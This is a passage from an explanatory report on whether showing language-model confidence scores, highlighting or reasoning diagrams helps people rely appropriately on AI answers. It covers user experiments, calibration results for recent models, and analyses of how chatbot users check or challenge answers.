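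Earlier results were more encouraging. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted uncertain parts of a language model's output in a search task, and Kim and colleagues list this study among those that support showing uncertainty, particularly when it is well calibrated. Bo and colleagues also cite a finding that highlighting reduced overreliance in information search. But highlighting could have this effect simply by making people more cautious.

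### Doubt about words, steps or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested both a number and highlighting, and included a group that saw neither. Its 192 participants, split into four groups of 48, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions of the kind Kim and colleagues used. All four groups saw the same answers from a small version of GPT-4o, which was right half the time, but each group saw a different display. The page also offered links and a search tool.

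One group saw a percentage for the whole answer, with a red bar whose length showed how uncertain the model was. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning (the study's "relation level"), in which the main claim and each argument for or against it had its own percentage. A third saw individual words shaded in red according to their probability, and could point at a word to see the exact figure. The percentages for the whole answer and the arguments were self-reported by the model, and the researchers warn that such figures are often overconfident.

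| Display | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Percentage for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Percentages in a diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Shading words raised overall agreement significantly, from 67% to 73%. The increase was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so people became less cautious without becoming more selective. Bo and colleagues found the opposite with highlighting. Perhaps shading had this effect because most words stayed pale, which people took as reassurance about the whole answer. In the LSAT experiment, people had also chosen a different answer from the model's before they saw the highlights, and may have welcomed a reason to keep it.

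The single percentage did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. The gap between how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong was nearly ten points narrower than with no display, so people were if anything less selective. However, the study found no significant difference between the displays in how agreement depended on whether the AI was right. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap from about 22 points narrower to three points wider. The experiment is therefore consistent with harm or no effect, but not with much improvement in selectivity from a percentage of this quality.

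People who saw it were also slightly less sure of their own final answers (4.09 on a five-point scale, against 4.25 with no display). In the larger trial with language models described earlier, stated confidence made people surer. The results may differ because that trial's interface emphasised how confident the model was, while this one coloured uncertainty red. People may respond differently to 80% confidence and 20% uncertainty, even though the two scores contain the same information.

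The diagram mainly reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% of those who saw no display, and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. Agreement with the AI and accuracy were about the same with or without the diagram, so it made people neither more cautious nor more selective in the answers they accepted. The researchers suspect that people used the diagram in place of outside checking because it seemed to lay out everything that mattered. One participant said they did not check because the tool had summarised all the key information.

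People who saw the diagram still searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, but only 16% of those it got right. Without any display, the difference was not significant. Interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study saw directing effort to doubtful answers as one use for confidence indicators, but doing so did not lead to more correct answers here.

The experiment can't show whether a percentage is better than shading as a format, because the two displays also gave different information. The percentage came from the model's statement about its answer, while the shading came from word probabilities. The researchers accepted this because each level of detail needs its own method, and they wanted displays like those that real products might use. Isolating the effect of format would require showing the same score for each answer to some people as a number and to others as a phrase or a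 colour.

Even so, a better format would probably not have helped these participants much. Many already distrusted AI answers, and without any display they reported searching the internet for about half the answers, far more often than the people who saw plain answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so a reminder to be careful could add little. They often could not settle the question even after searching. One participant described carefully verifying the answers through web searches and felt very confident in the results, but got only half of them right, no better than chance.

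## Current models and chatbots in ordinary use

The AI was right half the time in both of those medical experiments, and most of the language models in the earlier experiments are several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes. According to OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's flagship model of September 2026 scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Such a model should rarely miss the elementary mathematics or high school biology questions in the 2024 experiment.

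At least the less powerful models still make many mistakes on harder tests. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. None is among today's strongest. The tests included MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions with free-text answers. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, depending on the model and the test. The earlier experiments apply better to questions that a current model often gets wrong than to those it nearly always gets right.

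### When the model is rarely wrong

Suppose a model is right on 95% of four-option questions (a round figure for illustration) and a participant answers 60 of them. The model will make about three mistakes, so someone who copies every answer can expect to get 57 right. Correcting all three mistakes would add only five percentage points. A participant who overrules the model ten times, including on all three mistakes, gains at most three questions and loses seven.

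A confidence score could help by pointing to the three mistakes, but it would have to separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The formula from Li and Steyvers gives these gains over always copying, for an ideal user who is equally likely to be right alone on every question:

| User right alone | Gain if the scores have an AUROC of 0.75 | Gain if the scores have an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
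| 70% | 0.04 points | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |

The first figure amounts to one extra right answer in about 2,300 questions. This user should overrule the model only when its chance of being right falls below 70%, which happens on about 0.6% of the questions.

Such a model also makes overreliance hard to measure. If each person sees three mistakes, an individual's overreliance rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Detecting a difference between 60% overreliance in one group and 50% in another, with the usual 80% power, takes about 384 decisions on wrong answers per group. Each group would need 128 people if each person sees three mistakes, but only 15 if each sees 27, as Ana did. These figures treat every decision as independent, so a real study would need more people. And if everyone gets the same 60 questions, the result depends on the same three mistakes, however many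 people take part. A study with 30 different mistakes would need about 600 questions.

Researchers could instead pick questions that the model gets wrong, but this changes what the scores mean. Among all its answers, right ones outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, an answer scored 90% has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. Showing people equal numbers of right and wrong answers divides those odds by 19, so the share of answers scored 90% that are right becomes

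$$\frac{9}{9+19} \approx 32\%.$$

If a study added questions because the model got them wrong, participants would see badly overconfident scores even from a model whose scores are accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their income experiment by selecting cases from each confidence band, regardless of whether the AI was right. This method includes more mistakes and keeps the scores calibrated, provided that they vary enough to fill the lower bands.

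Errors in the test also matter more. If 2% of the questions had a wrong answer key and the model answered all of them correctly, two fifths of its recorded mistakes would actually be correct answers. An experiment would then count people who accepted those answers as overreliant. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many items in Humanity's Last Exam and tested models before and after. Faults in the original items had caused much of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent overconfidence on them. After the corrections, its accuracy on those items rose from 20% to 50%, and the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 59 to 27 on a scale of 100.

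### How informative stated confidence is now

Even so, recent models tend to overstate their confidence on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on tasks that included science questions, reading comprehension and logic problems from the LSAT. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the LSAT problems, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

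Michael and colleagues varied only the difficulty of the question. They asked the models to guess how old a person of a given sex and minimum age would be at death, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They then compared those probabilities with official life tables. The average stated probability was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the questions got easier, but not by enough. A single correction, such as subtracting ten points from every score, would therefore make the scores more accurate on hard questions and less accurate on easy ones.

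The five reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But here a model can judge a question's difficulty from its wording, since a one-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year one. A user with a factual question needs the model to recognise when a particular piece of its knowledge is unreliable, which may be a different ability.

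ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used 200 new four-option questions and 15 models, including several from 2026. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. These results are for three models and a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question:

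| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not given in the text | 0.367 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated confidence contains information about which answers are right. The same calculation for the volunteer gives 0.208, about twice the volunteer's actual score, so the volunteer's confidence was even more informative relative to this baseline. This test is probably easier than MMLU in one respect, because a model can recognise the unknowable questions from their wording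 and state 25%.

On other tasks, a strong model's scores may hardly vary. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on questions that the model researched itself. In the condition labelled "buried", it stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of 123 answers, and about 96 of those were right. A user who rejected every answer below 90% would have avoided four of its 26 mistakes and lost one right answer. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave more varied scores.

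A high confidence score can also mean different things for models with similar overall calibration. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same average calibration error, 0.12, but at the highest confidence level the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Someone who had learned to trust GPT-5.2's top rating could not safely trust Gemini 3.1's as much.

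### Commitment to an answer

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. A model answered a question, then saw its answer in a separate prompt and chose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third prompt, it decided whether to abstain or commit to the answer, which would supposedly go to a user. The first two prompts did not mention this decision.

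Four models answered without writing out any reasoning: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and a version of Qwen 3. They worked on MMLU-Pro and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran had converted to four options. The ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones was as follows:

| Score | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option, rescaled | 0.62 to 0.80 |
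| Confidence label | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Stated number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 |

The labels predicted whether the model would commit or abstain better than they predicted whether it was right. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The median difference for the option probabilities was only 0.02. The four reasoning models showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median difference of 0.16.

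This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its confidence was below 60%, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however often its answers were right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the confidence labels that the option probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This supports the idea that the labels partly reflect a readiness to commit to an answer. The test assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer, which is plausible for the first four models but doubtful for the reasoning models.

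The low AUROCs for correctness matter more to users than the explanation does, because a confidence label that predicts the model's next choice is of little help in deciding whether an answer is right. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 stated 100% confidence for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, although all four models answered fewer than half of the test's questions correctly.

Option probabilities lose much of their advantage in reasoning models. Once a model has written "so the answer is C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran mostly got round this by cutting off the reasoning after 95% of its length and asking for the current answer, though on SuperGPQA-hard, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, the reading came after the reasoning had finished. The AUROCs for correctness on the multiple-choice tests were:

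| Model | Test | Option probability | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA-hard | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3, with reasoning | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3, with reasoning | SuperGPQA-hard | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Neither kind of score is better in every case, and none of the figures reaches 0.75, the lower of the two values in the example with the 95% accurate model. Larger models might do better, but these figures are no reason to expect a large benefit from showing such scores beside answers that are nearly always right.

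### Which scores a product could show

Stated confidence is the easiest score to display because any chatbot can produce it, and users can ask for it without a special interface. Option probabilities are harder to obtain. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, companies often restrict access to them, so a firm that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to get them. Michael and colleagues could not obtain usable ones for OpenAI's o3 or for DeepSeek's models. Option probabilities also require a list of options, which most questions to a chatbot lack.

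A product could also run the same question through the model several times and show how often the answers agree. If eight of ten attempts give C, the score is 80%. This works without access to the model's internals, but ten attempts cost about ten times as much, and a wrong answer repeated every time would score 100%. The trained estimator from Kapoor and colleagues doesn't need repeated attempts, but the developer must first collect graded answers and check that the estimates still hold when the model or the type of question changes.

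Michael and colleagues quote the standing notice in ChatGPT, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and say that other chatbots carry similar warnings. A chatbot with such a notice might also show numeric confidence in some settings. Finding out which products do show scores, rather than which could, would require checking each product and its current documentation. One help page that doesn't mention scores would be weak evidence that a product never shows them.

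### Checking and challenging in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how people respond to chatbots outside experiments, analysing 489,283 answers together with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to have collected. In 368,644 cases, the answer contained something that could be checked and the user's reply engaged with it.

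A language model classified these replies as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction), or accepting (simply going on). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. The rate was about 71% or higher in the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing.

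People responded only slightly differently when an answer expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the answer contained uncertain language. If people normally check 12 answers for every 100 they accept, they would check about 13 for every 100 when the answers are uncertain. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical help, uncertain answers were followed by slightly more checking but 14% less challenging, relative to accepting.

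These figures don't show that uncertain wording caused people to check. Models may express more doubt about difficult questions, which users may be more inclined to check anyway. Difficulty could also explain the agreement results in the 2024 MMLU experiment. The word patterns used to detect uncertainty were imperfect too, as a human reviewer agreed with the flag on 72% of a sample of about 20 flagged answers. Biswas and Lin didn't code for numeric scores.

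The betting game described earlier suggested that a few confident errors can make people wary for a long time. The conversation records can't show whether this happens in ordinary use, because they don't include which answers were wrong. Users challenged 34.6% of answers immediately after challenging one, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, about three quarters of this gap remained, so most of it reflects differences between conversations rather than reactions to the previous answer.

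Conversation records miss much of what people do to check an answer. Suppose two people get the same wrong answer from a chatbot. The first asks "Are you sure?", the chatbot repeats the answer, and the person uses it. The second looks the question up in a textbook, finds the right answer and asks the chatbot about something related. Under Biswas and Lin's categories, the first person would count as checking and the second as accepting, although only the second avoided the mistake. A person who gets an answer and leaves without replying doesn't appear in the analysis.

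The records also lack most of the data needed to measure appropriate reliance. They have no answer key, usually don't include the user's first answer, and rarely include the final decision. More checking could mean that people caught more errors, or that they spent more time doubting correct answers. Even if some chatbots in the records showed numeric scores and others didn't, the effect of the score would be unclear, because the chatbots would also differ in their users, questions and answer quality.

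A field trial would have to show the score to a random half of users and record their final answers to questions with known solutions. None of the studies described so far did this in a product people already used for their own purposes. A quiz or exam-preparation service could do it, since its users choose among options and it has the answer key. If accuracy were around 95% and the answers were independent, detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 7,400 answers per group. That is far more than the 1,200 per group in the 2024 experiment, but a service with a few thousand users could collect that many.
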